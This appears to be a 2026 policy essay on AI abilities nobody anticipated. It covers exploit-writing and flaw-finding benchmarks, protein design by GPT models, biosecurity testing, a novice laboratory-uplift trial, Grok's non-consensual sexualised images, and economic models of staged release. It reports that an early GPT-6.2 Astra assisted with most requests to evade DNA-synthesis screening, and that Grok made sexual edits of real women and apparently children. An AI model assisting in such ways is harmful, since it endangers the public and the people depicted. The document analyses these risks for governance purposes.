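The evidence on exploits comes closer to real software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two new collections of flaws that had already been repaired. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome 21 times. No other model did so with the same set-up, though one did so twice with its own scaffold. On a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the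 Claude trials themselves, but university researchers led the building of both tests and checked the results of the first.

They also predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. OpenAI caught up by the end of the year, so people had to plan for an ability that had surprised them in April. The company reports that its GPT-6 Astra, without its production safeguards, scored 100% on the browser test, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework.

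### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Some partners repaired them quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Browser makers have paid staff who can do this, but much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

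Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The count covers its Claude models in general, including an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how it stood in May, which allows a comparison:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
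| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of fixed flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled, leaving volunteers with thousands of reports to work through. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of a little over three fixes a day. The number of fixes is probably somewhat too low, because maintainers may repair a flaw without telling Anthropic. Reporting a flaw makes nobody safer until someone has written a repair and users have installed it. Anthropic acknowledges that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can check, disclose and patch them.

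Some security specialists doubt that the model was as special as these totals suggest. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a fantastic PR move, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months. It considers AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws but reports many discrepancies in the ledger, including publication dates that do not match the day an entry appeared.

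The results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support the doubters. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. But recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

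Epoch AI tried to settle this using public records. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models run on the same code with the same funding might have produced the same rise. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance at writing exploits. It sees a clearer advantage at finding flaws in the model's fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

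That reading seems right, and it means that the clearest gain was in the skill attackers need most, while the documented benefit came from the skill in which the gain is least certain. So far, the harm is mostly potential. Epoch AI's review describes no real attack carried out with Mythos Preview, and fewer people had access to the model than would have after a general release.

### Designing proteins

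General-purpose models have also gained abilities in protein design, which used to need specialised models. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and many drugs work by attaching to one. Designers therefore often want a small new protein, called a binder, that fits a chosen spot on a target. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design binders by reasoning and writing code.

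*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for binders to five human proteins, including PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs. A specialised program, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the most promising candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and tested them in the laboratory, where 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding. Every target had at least one such design, but the number ranged from 18 for the protein IL-17A to one for TrkA.

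The 10.9% is the success rate of several programs used together, including GPT-6.2. Measuring GPT-6.2's contribution would require passing shapes from another source through the same later steps. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), but that figure comes from a separate experiment and allows only a rough comparison. On a computer-based test of design, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while a newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7% against RFdiffusion's 27.8%.

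In other experiments, GPT models wrote the amino acid sequences themselves. They redesigned the parts of antibody fragments that bind a target, and 128 of 182 variants (70%) bound in one group and 179 of 272 (66%) in another. These rates are much higher, but the models were modifying proteins that already worked. OpenAI's best internal model was poor at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence alone, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. Binding is only the first step towards a medicine, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic.

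This ability was not entirely unforeseen. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, so it did not depend on the public to discover the ability. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had also already found that the previous flagship excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. But a model sold for general use can now do part of the creative work without a specialised design model. The skill is patchy, as GPT-3's programming was in 2020, and specialised tools still beat it in some areas.

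### The same skill and biological misuse

The same design skill can produce a protein that blocks a harmful signal in the body or one that blocks a signal the body needs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's view that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. OpenAI therefore tests whether its models can invent new methods in computational biology, and grades the methods on how novel they are and how well they work. It uses harmless prediction tasks as a stand-in for threats that nobody has thought of.

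Moving the skill from specialised tools into a chatbot could raise the risk of misuse, because many more people can use a chatbot. It could also lower the risk, because a company that runs a chatbot can watch for suspicious requests, while somebody who has downloaded a specialised design tool can use it unobserved. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, observes that the large AI companies have at least begun to address misuse, unlike many developers of biological AI models.

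SecureBio, an outside tester, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%, but finds no distinct jump from earlier models. A more worrying result came from a test made up of requests for help in getting orders past the checks that companies make before they synthesise DNA. With the separate safety filters switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, while an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them.

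SecureBio, an outside tester, reported this, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so the public was never exposed to the gap as SecureBio measured it. But the lapse is an example of an unanticipated change in tendency rather than ability. The new model was far more likely than its predecessor to attempt the task but no better at it, scoring slightly lower when testers removed its safeguards.

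### What novices managed in a laboratory

High scores on biology tests need not mean that a model can help an untrained person do anything dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give novices such help in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone, without being taught the methods, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

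The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 did so with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among participants who attended almost every session. People with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than without it.

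The headline figure is only partly reassuring, because so few people finished in either group. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

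Experts and skilled amateur forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices would finish with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because video is a better way to learn to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, which beginners have trouble spotting.

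Results differ for tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly after statistical adjustment, while novices without it answered about 5% correctly. The study's often-quoted figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI. Protein design is also done at a computer, so the obstacles that stopped Hong and colleagues' participants would not stop someone from designing a protein, though they might well stop them from making it.

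The trial has limited bearing on GPT-6.2, which appeared more than a year after the trial ended. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The design step may have been the obstacle for them, and OpenAI says its models can now perform that step. The trial is therefore not evidence that the protein result is harmless, but it is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of danger.

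### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly, under the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The victims had not consented, and the images had little legitimate value to offset the harm.

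xAI had built image editing on purpose, and its misuse was easy to foresee. The undressing app DeepNude had appeared in 2019. xAI's own rules for users prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so whoever wrote them had evidently thought of the misuse. But xAI did not enforce the rule in the product. In August 2025 it had launched a "spicy" mode for sexual images and video, and journalists soon used it to make nude videos of a celebrity.

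The harm was foreseeable, but xAI had not guarded against it. The scale was arguably harder to predict. Anyone on X could make a request in a public reply, others saw the result and copied the idea, and it became a craze, which a test of the model alone would not have shown. But xAI did not need to predict three million images to decide against making the first few, and users would have lost very little if it had refused sexualised edits of real people. It announced technical restrictions in mid-January, within weeks of the outcry, which suggests that it had not lacked the technical means. The EU has since banned AI applications of this kind.

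Grok therefore doesn't belong in a list of unforeseen abilities. Companies have a reason to call a harm unforeseeable, because that makes it sound like bad luck. They can also be tempted to say that a skill "emerged" by itself, as with Mythos Preview, because that makes a model sound more impressive.

### How far a list of cases can be trusted

Cases like these come to notice because they are striking. Suppose that users discover B beneficial abilities and H harmful ones, and that researchers and journalists write up a share r_B of the beneficial and r_H of the harmful. Then:

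harmful cases on record ÷ beneficial cases on record = (H ÷ B) × (r_H ÷ r_B)

If 1% of 1,000 useful discoveries and 80% of 10 harmful ones are written up, the record will contain 10 useful cases and 8 harmful ones. It will look almost balanced, although useful discoveries outnumber harmful ones by a hundred to one. The bias can also run the other way, because criminals who find new uses for a model have good reason to hide them, while companies publicize useful ones. Nobody knows what share of either kind is reported, so counting cases can't give the true proportion.

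Benefits are also spread across many people, who may each gain very little. If a model saves ten million people one minute a day, it saves about 167,000 hours daily, but no one gains enough to report it. Most Firefox users will never know which of the 271 extra fixes protected them, if any did. A harm of the same total size is easier to see when it falls on a few people, as it did on the women whose photographs Grok altered.

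Averted harms are harder still to count, because an attack that never happens leaves no trace. The value of the repairs to open-source software is roughly:

harm averted = flaws fixed × chance that an attacker would have used each one × average damage

If each of the 629 known fixes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $1 million in damage, their total expected benefit would be about $629,000. If the chance were one in ten and the damage $10 million, it would be $629 million. Both sets of guesses are defensible, even though the results differ by a factor of 1,000.

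The fact that GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low, for the same reason. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack using AI is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. After a year without an attack, that person should still give the 20% figure a probability of 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%, down from 50%.

A single case can prove that something is possible. Three completed runs through AISI's simulated network refute the claim that no model can carry out a long attack by itself. Learning how often something happens, or how much difference a model makes, requires a comparison. Hong and colleagues had one, chose their main measure in advance and published a result that few had expected, so their trial is better evidence than many anecdotes, even with only nine successes in total. Epoch AI's count of flaws also has a baseline, but models improved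 and spending rose at the same time. Running an older model over the same code with the same budget would help to separate the two effects.

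## How to decide on release when benefits and harms are unknown

A developer deciding whether to release a model can err by releasing one that proves harmful or by withholding one that would have proved valuable. Guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely, because a developer that demands stronger evidence of safety will hold back more good models as well as more bad ones.

Mistaken releases are also easier to discover than mistaken refusals to release. A harmful release has victims, who may complain, but when a company withholds a useful model, nobody learns what it would have done. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 in the laboratory, outside users could not have discovered that it could write code. Officials who hear only from the victims of releases will tend to block too many. Companies will tend to err in the other direction if they earn money from releases and do not pay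 for harm to outsiders.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rule is fairly moderate because it is limited to serious threats and cost-effective measures.

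The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, went further in its 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write safety rules that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It added that the larger a system's possible effects, the more confident developers should be that it is safe.

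Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, takes the opposite position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that the law should let people experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they arise, and basing policy on the worst case will prevent the best outcomes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a similar view from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects serious problems in cybersecurity and biology but thinks the only way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn".

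Supporters of this position add that restrictions, too, can be hard to undo. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that took effect in 1970. According to the essay, the law's drawbacks were obvious almost from the start, yet for decades hardly anyone tried to improve it.

The moderate versions of these positions have much in common, because each makes an exception for serious harm. They differ mainly over who has to produce the evidence. The letter calls for developers to show that a system is safe, while Thierer expects objectors to show that it is dangerous. Neither developers nor objectors can produce evidence about an ability that nobody has discovered, so whether the system is released depends on which rule applies by default.

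Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, judge in hindsight that the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a great deal. The second reason is stronger. A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk was small, but if researchers could have learned those lessons only by building the systems, a pause would have delayed the knowledge it was meant to produce.

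### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge of Aston University described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know which changes it needs. By the time its harmful effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. He also advised them to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to correct. Apart from a release's likely benefits and harms, it therefore matters how soon people would detect a harm and how much of the release they could then undo.

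Economists had already worked out part of the theory of irreversibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Development can be postponed but not undone, so if better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

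That argument favours waiting only if information arrives while one waits. Economists who study AI disagree about whether it does.

### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines the case in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In the model, a planner who cares about society as a whole chooses the level of adoption x, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. The technology is harmful with probability μ, in which case each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. A discount factor δ, below 1, reduces the value of second-period benefits and damage.

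Wider use reveals harm sooner. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x, the level of adoption. The planner always discovers the harm under full adoption, discovers it 30% of the time when adoption is 0.3, and learns nothing if no one adopts the technology.

With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, adoption would be worthwhile for a planner who could learn nothing if b − μd is positive, that is, if μ is below 1/3.

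Now suppose that adoption is reversible. A planner who adopts fully in the first period expects to gain b − μd. If the technology turns out to be harmful, the planner withdraws it and gets nothing more. If not, which has probability 1 − μ, the planner continues and gains b again. The expected payoff is:

(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when:

μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb) = 1.9 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 0.49

When μ is between 0.33 and 0.49, the expected damage μd is greater than the benefit b, but the planner should still adopt the technology, accepting an expected loss in the first period in order to learn from its use. Partial adoption is never best here, because the payoff has no peak between no adoption and full adoption.

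If adoption is irreversible, the planner can expand it in the second period but not reduce it. A planner who starts at level x and moves to full adoption if no harm appears can expect:

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The second term is the value of learning. Use exposes a harm with probability μx, and the planner then avoids a net loss of d − b on the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted. This term is zero at either extreme, since with no adoption the planner learns nothing, and after full adoption there is nobody left to protect. The best starting level is:

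x = 1/2 + (b − μd) ÷ (2δμ(d − b))

With these numbers, the formula gives full adoption as the best level until μ reaches 1/4.8, or about 0.21. The best level then falls gradually to about 0.41 at μ = 0.37. Beyond that point, even the best partial adoption has a negative expected payoff, so the planner should not adopt at all.

| Probability of harm (μ) | No learning possible | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
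|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Full | Full | Full |
| 0.25 | Full | Full | 78% |
| 0.35 | None | Full | 46% |
| 0.45 | None | Full | None |
| 0.60 | None | None | None |

These thresholds follow from the payoffs in Gans's draft, but they differ from the ones printed there. The draft has d − δb where the payoff gives d + δb, which would raise the reversible threshold to 0.90. It also allows partial irreversible adoption up to 0.42, because it omits the comparison with adopting nothing. These errors do not affect the main conclusion, which also appears in the abstract of the published version, Gans (2025).

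At μ = 0.45, reversibility alone is enough to change the decision, because a reversible release has an expected payoff of 0.145, while full irreversible adoption would lose 0.665. When adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning also leads planners to make less extreme choices. At μ = 0.25 it leads an optimist to hold back 22% of adoption, and at μ = 0.35 it leads a pessimist to try some.

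Gans's assumption that people learn only from use is realistic for some harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without deployment. The craze for altering photographs with Grok was another. But developers can study other dangers in a laboratory, for example by testing whether a model can break into a simulated network.

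### How much a small release can teach

Gans also assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use. This is why the best reversible release is all or nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that the first users teach the most. In their model, the chance that a test produces information is:

(n ÷ κ)^a

Here n is the number of people in the test, κ is the number needed to guarantee an answer, and a is below 1. If a is 0.5, a test with κ/4 people has an even chance of giving an answer.

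This can change the decision. With μ = 0.45 again, suppose that releasing a model to 20% of users would expose a harm 85% of the time. If the release is reversible, the expected payoff is about 0.30, twice that of releasing the model to everyone. Even if those 20% could never give up the model, the payoff would be about 0.17, whereas under Gans's assumption no irreversible release was worthwhile. How quickly a small release exposes harm can therefore matter as much as whether anyone can undo the release.

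*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, argues for running more small experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of pausing development. But developers cannot release open weights on a small scale first.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers left to decide for themselves test on more people than is best for society, or skip the test and release to everyone. They do so because they bear only part of any harm to outsiders and are more optimistic than the rest of society.

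### Learning from the passage of time

Researchers may also learn about a technology without wider use, which Gans calls "lab learning". Suppose one period in the laboratory has an even chance of exposing a harm. The planner waits for that period, then adopts the technology fully if the laboratory finds nothing. At μ = 0.45, this plan has an expected payoff of 0.09. That is better than an irreversible release, which the planner would reject under Gans's assumptions, but worse than a full reversible release, which has an expected payoff of 0.145.

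Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that learns in this way. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. The number of sectors that have adopted the technology does not affect how fast the economy learns this.

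A sector should adopt once the damage it threatens is below a threshold L. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in proportion to the quality of the new technology, because a more capable technology does more harm when someone misuses it. The threshold satisfies:

(L − α) ÷ (ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q)) ÷ (μλη) − e^(−q) ÷ (ρ − g_O)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
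| q | Logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's | 0 at first, then rising |
| μ | Current probability that there will ever be a disaster | 20% at first, then falling |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is one | 5%, or 20 years on average |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate | 4% |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth in quality of the old and new technologies | 2%, and either 2.6% or 3.8% |

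The term α − e^(−q) is what a sector gains immediately by switching, relative to the new technology's quality. The product μλη is the yearly risk that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector unable to switch back. As the gain grows and the risk shrinks, L rises, and sectors that threaten more damage can adopt. Damage in the example ranges from one to five times a sector's output, spread evenly, which gives these rates of adoption:

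| Year | Probability of a disaster still to come | Sectors adopting, growth of 2.6% | Sectors adopting, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first decades, the technology that improves faster spreads more slowly. We can see why by multiplying both sides of the formula by ρ − g_N, which is 1.4 percentage points for the slower technology and only 0.2 for the faster one. The smaller difference lowers the threshold. Faster improvement means that a disaster would do more damage in every later year. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. Early on, the faster technology can still be more widely adopted, because its advantage over the old one grows more quickly.

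This result applies only when a disaster would do more damage than the sector produces. For smaller damages, Acemoglu and Lensman find instead that faster improvement justifies wider adoption, so their work does not support a general case for slowing the most promising technologies. However, they add that if the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it is large calls for a longer delay.

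The decades-long schedule depends heavily on how fast people learn. If any disaster would arrive after an average of two years instead of 20, the formula gives full adoption of the slower technology after about 12 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and warn that the values of the main quantities are very uncertain. They also note that early use might speed up learning, a possibility their model excludes.

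Safety knowledge gained by waiting can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this knowledge as losing value as AI systems become more capable. If half of it survives each unit of progress, an eighth survives three units. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, so a pause now could achieve less than an equally long one later. But a developer that puts off the research is exposed to the dangers that arise in the meantime.

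### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning from use with learning from time. They consider one firm that decides how far to scale up a technology, and a regulator that can tax the firm or forbid it to go further. "Scale" may mean how far the firm develops the technology or how widely it deploys it. The main assumptions are these:

- The technology is either good or bad. Greater scale helps society if it is good and harms society if it is bad.
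- The firm can increase the scale or hold it steady, but cannot reduce it.
- The firm and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is good. The firm then learns at least as much as the regulator, and may learn much more.
- The firm is keener to expand than society would be, because it bears only part of the harm or takes a larger share of the gains.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on a technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. At any time, the firm can choose any scale below the current cap and pays no tax.

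In Gans's irreversible example with μ = 0.25, the regulator would cap adoption at 78% in the first period, then remove the cap if no harm appeared and otherwise keep adoption where it was.

In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of taxes and caps offers society a better guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm may learn and however keen it is to expand. No policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not. The speed limit never does worse than that plan. A firm that stays below the cap has seen bad news or is waiting for more information, and since the firm is keener to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society.

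A regulator may announce a tax today and later find that another rule would serve it better, and a firm that expects this can act to influence the change. The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Any other policy with the same guarantee must impose the same cap. If it also rewards the firm for moving up to the cap, the regulator could do better by removing the reward, because the firm would then sometimes stop earlier.

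Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a tax alone can fail. If the harm would come as a single catastrophe, each month without one makes the firm slightly more optimistic. That is just enough for the firm to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The paper calls this "weak optimism" and shows that under many taxes the possible loss to society has no limit. A hard cap prevents unlimited loss because the firm has to stop at the cap, however optimistic it has become.

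In these theorems, "worst case" covers every way the firm might learn and every degree of eagerness to expand, but not every way the technology might be harmful. The regulator still needs to estimate how likely the technology is to be bad and how bad it would be at each scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

Scale is also an imperfect measure of danger from an AI model. A user may discover a prompt or build a scaffold that brings out a dangerous ability while the model and its number of users stay the same. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension in which a harmful technology becomes safe as society develops protections, but it does not include the opposite change, in which someone discovers a dangerous ability in a released model.

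### Harms that nobody has described

All of these models begin with a probability of harm. An insurer can estimate the probability of fire from records of past fires, but nobody has records of an ability that has yet to appear. A developer can still assign a probability to "some serious harm we have not thought of", and one that releases a system without doing so is in effect assuming that the probability is small. But any such estimate is little more than judgement, and reasonable people may differ by a factor of ten or more.

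Harms can also go unnoticed, a problem that a better estimate would not solve. Gans's model assumes that full use always exposes a harm, so a period without a reported harm is evidence that the system is safe. That is reasonable if people know what to look for. But an undescribed harm may occur without anyone recognising it or connecting it to the AI system, and some harms take years to appear. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting short-run effects differ from long-run ones, so some doubt remains even after a successful test.

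To see how much this matters, suppose that full use exposes a harm in the first period only with probability s. A reversible release is then worthwhile when:

μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ ((1 + δ)d − δs(d − b))

With the same numbers, the threshold falls from 0.49 at s = 1 to 0.40 at s = 0.5, and to 0.33 at s = 0, where use provides no information. At μ = 0.45, release is worthwhile only if s is at least 0.82. The case for releasing a model to learn from its use is therefore weakest for the harms that are hardest to recognise, and many unanticipated harms may be hard to recognise.

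Harm can also continue after a company withdraws a model, since switching it off does not recover stolen data or cure people who have fallen ill. If the damage from the first period continued through the second even after the planner withdrew the technology, the expected payoff of full release at μ = 0.45 would fall from 0.145 to about −1.07. Anyone deciding on a release therefore needs to consider both whether the company can withdraw the model and what it could do about the damage by then.

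### Unknown benefits and rival developers

Gans, Acemoglu and Lensman treat the benefit of the technology as known, but users also discover unexpected benefits. Suppose b, previously fixed at 1, has a one-in-five chance of being 4 and is otherwise 0.25, which keeps its average at 1. If use reveals the true value, the planner can continue with a technology whose benefits turn out to exceed even its damage. This raises the threshold for a reversible release from 0.49 to 0.51, and the increase would be larger if the possible benefits were more extreme. A planner who counts unforeseen harms but ignores unforeseen benefits will therefore be somewhat too cautious about reversible releases.

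The models also leave out rival developers. Gans's model has a planner who controls all adoption, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's has a single firm. But a company that withholds an AI model cannot stop others from building a similar one. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits within the year, so Anthropic could delay wide access to that ability by withholding the model from the public, but could not prevent it.

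Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares how withholding a model affects attackers and defenders. Skilled attackers may steal the model, copy its abilities or use a foreign equivalent, while many defenders have to wait for a public release. If an attacker or defender obtains a substitute at a yearly rate r, the chance that they still lack one after t years is e^(−rt). Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would have given access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

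This does not make release the better choice. Criminals with few skills or resources may have no substitute for the model, so they would gain almost the full benefit of its release. An attacker may also do more damage with the model than a defender can prevent. Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. A developer that withholds a model because rivals are far behind needs to know the size of its lead. If it instead releases the model because "others will do it anyway", it needs to know how soon they would do so and who would lack access until then.

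### Working backwards from the thresholds

A decision-maker who cannot estimate the probability of harm can still ask how high it would have to be to change the decision. Gans's formulas give these limits for full release, with δ = 0.9:

| Damage, as a multiple of the benefit | No learning possible | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 49% | 21% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
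| 300 | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.18% |

For large damages, the highest acceptable probability of harm is about three and a half times as high for a reversible release as for an irreversible one. Someone who thinks the probability of a harm 30 times the benefit is between 2% and 5% does not need a more exact figure, because a reversible release is acceptable throughout that range and a full irreversible one is unacceptable throughout it.

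If the probability ranges from 1% to 10%, the table doesn't settle whether to release, and more argument about the probability may not either. The developer can instead change the release, for example by starting with fewer users, watching more closely for harm or keeping the means to withdraw the model. The limits for reversible release apply only if use would expose the harm promptly and withdrawal would stop it. For a harm that spreads unnoticed or cannot be repaired, the limits for irreversible release are safer.

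## Releasing to some users first

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news, and published only the smallest version. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

Those were open weights, so OpenAI could pause between steps but could not undo a release. Companies with frontier models now mostly run them on their own computers and give some users access before others. Restricting access this way is one way to proceed when nobody knows how likely a harm is, because the company can still switch the model off after a few people have tried it.

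A developer can limit access to the whole model to a chosen group. It can also release the model widely but block certain functions, or loosen the safeguards for only some users. It can also keep the model to itself and provide finished work, such as repaired code. Anthropic has used all of these methods for its Mythos models, starting with the strictest.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model only through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at the launch: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain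 critical software.

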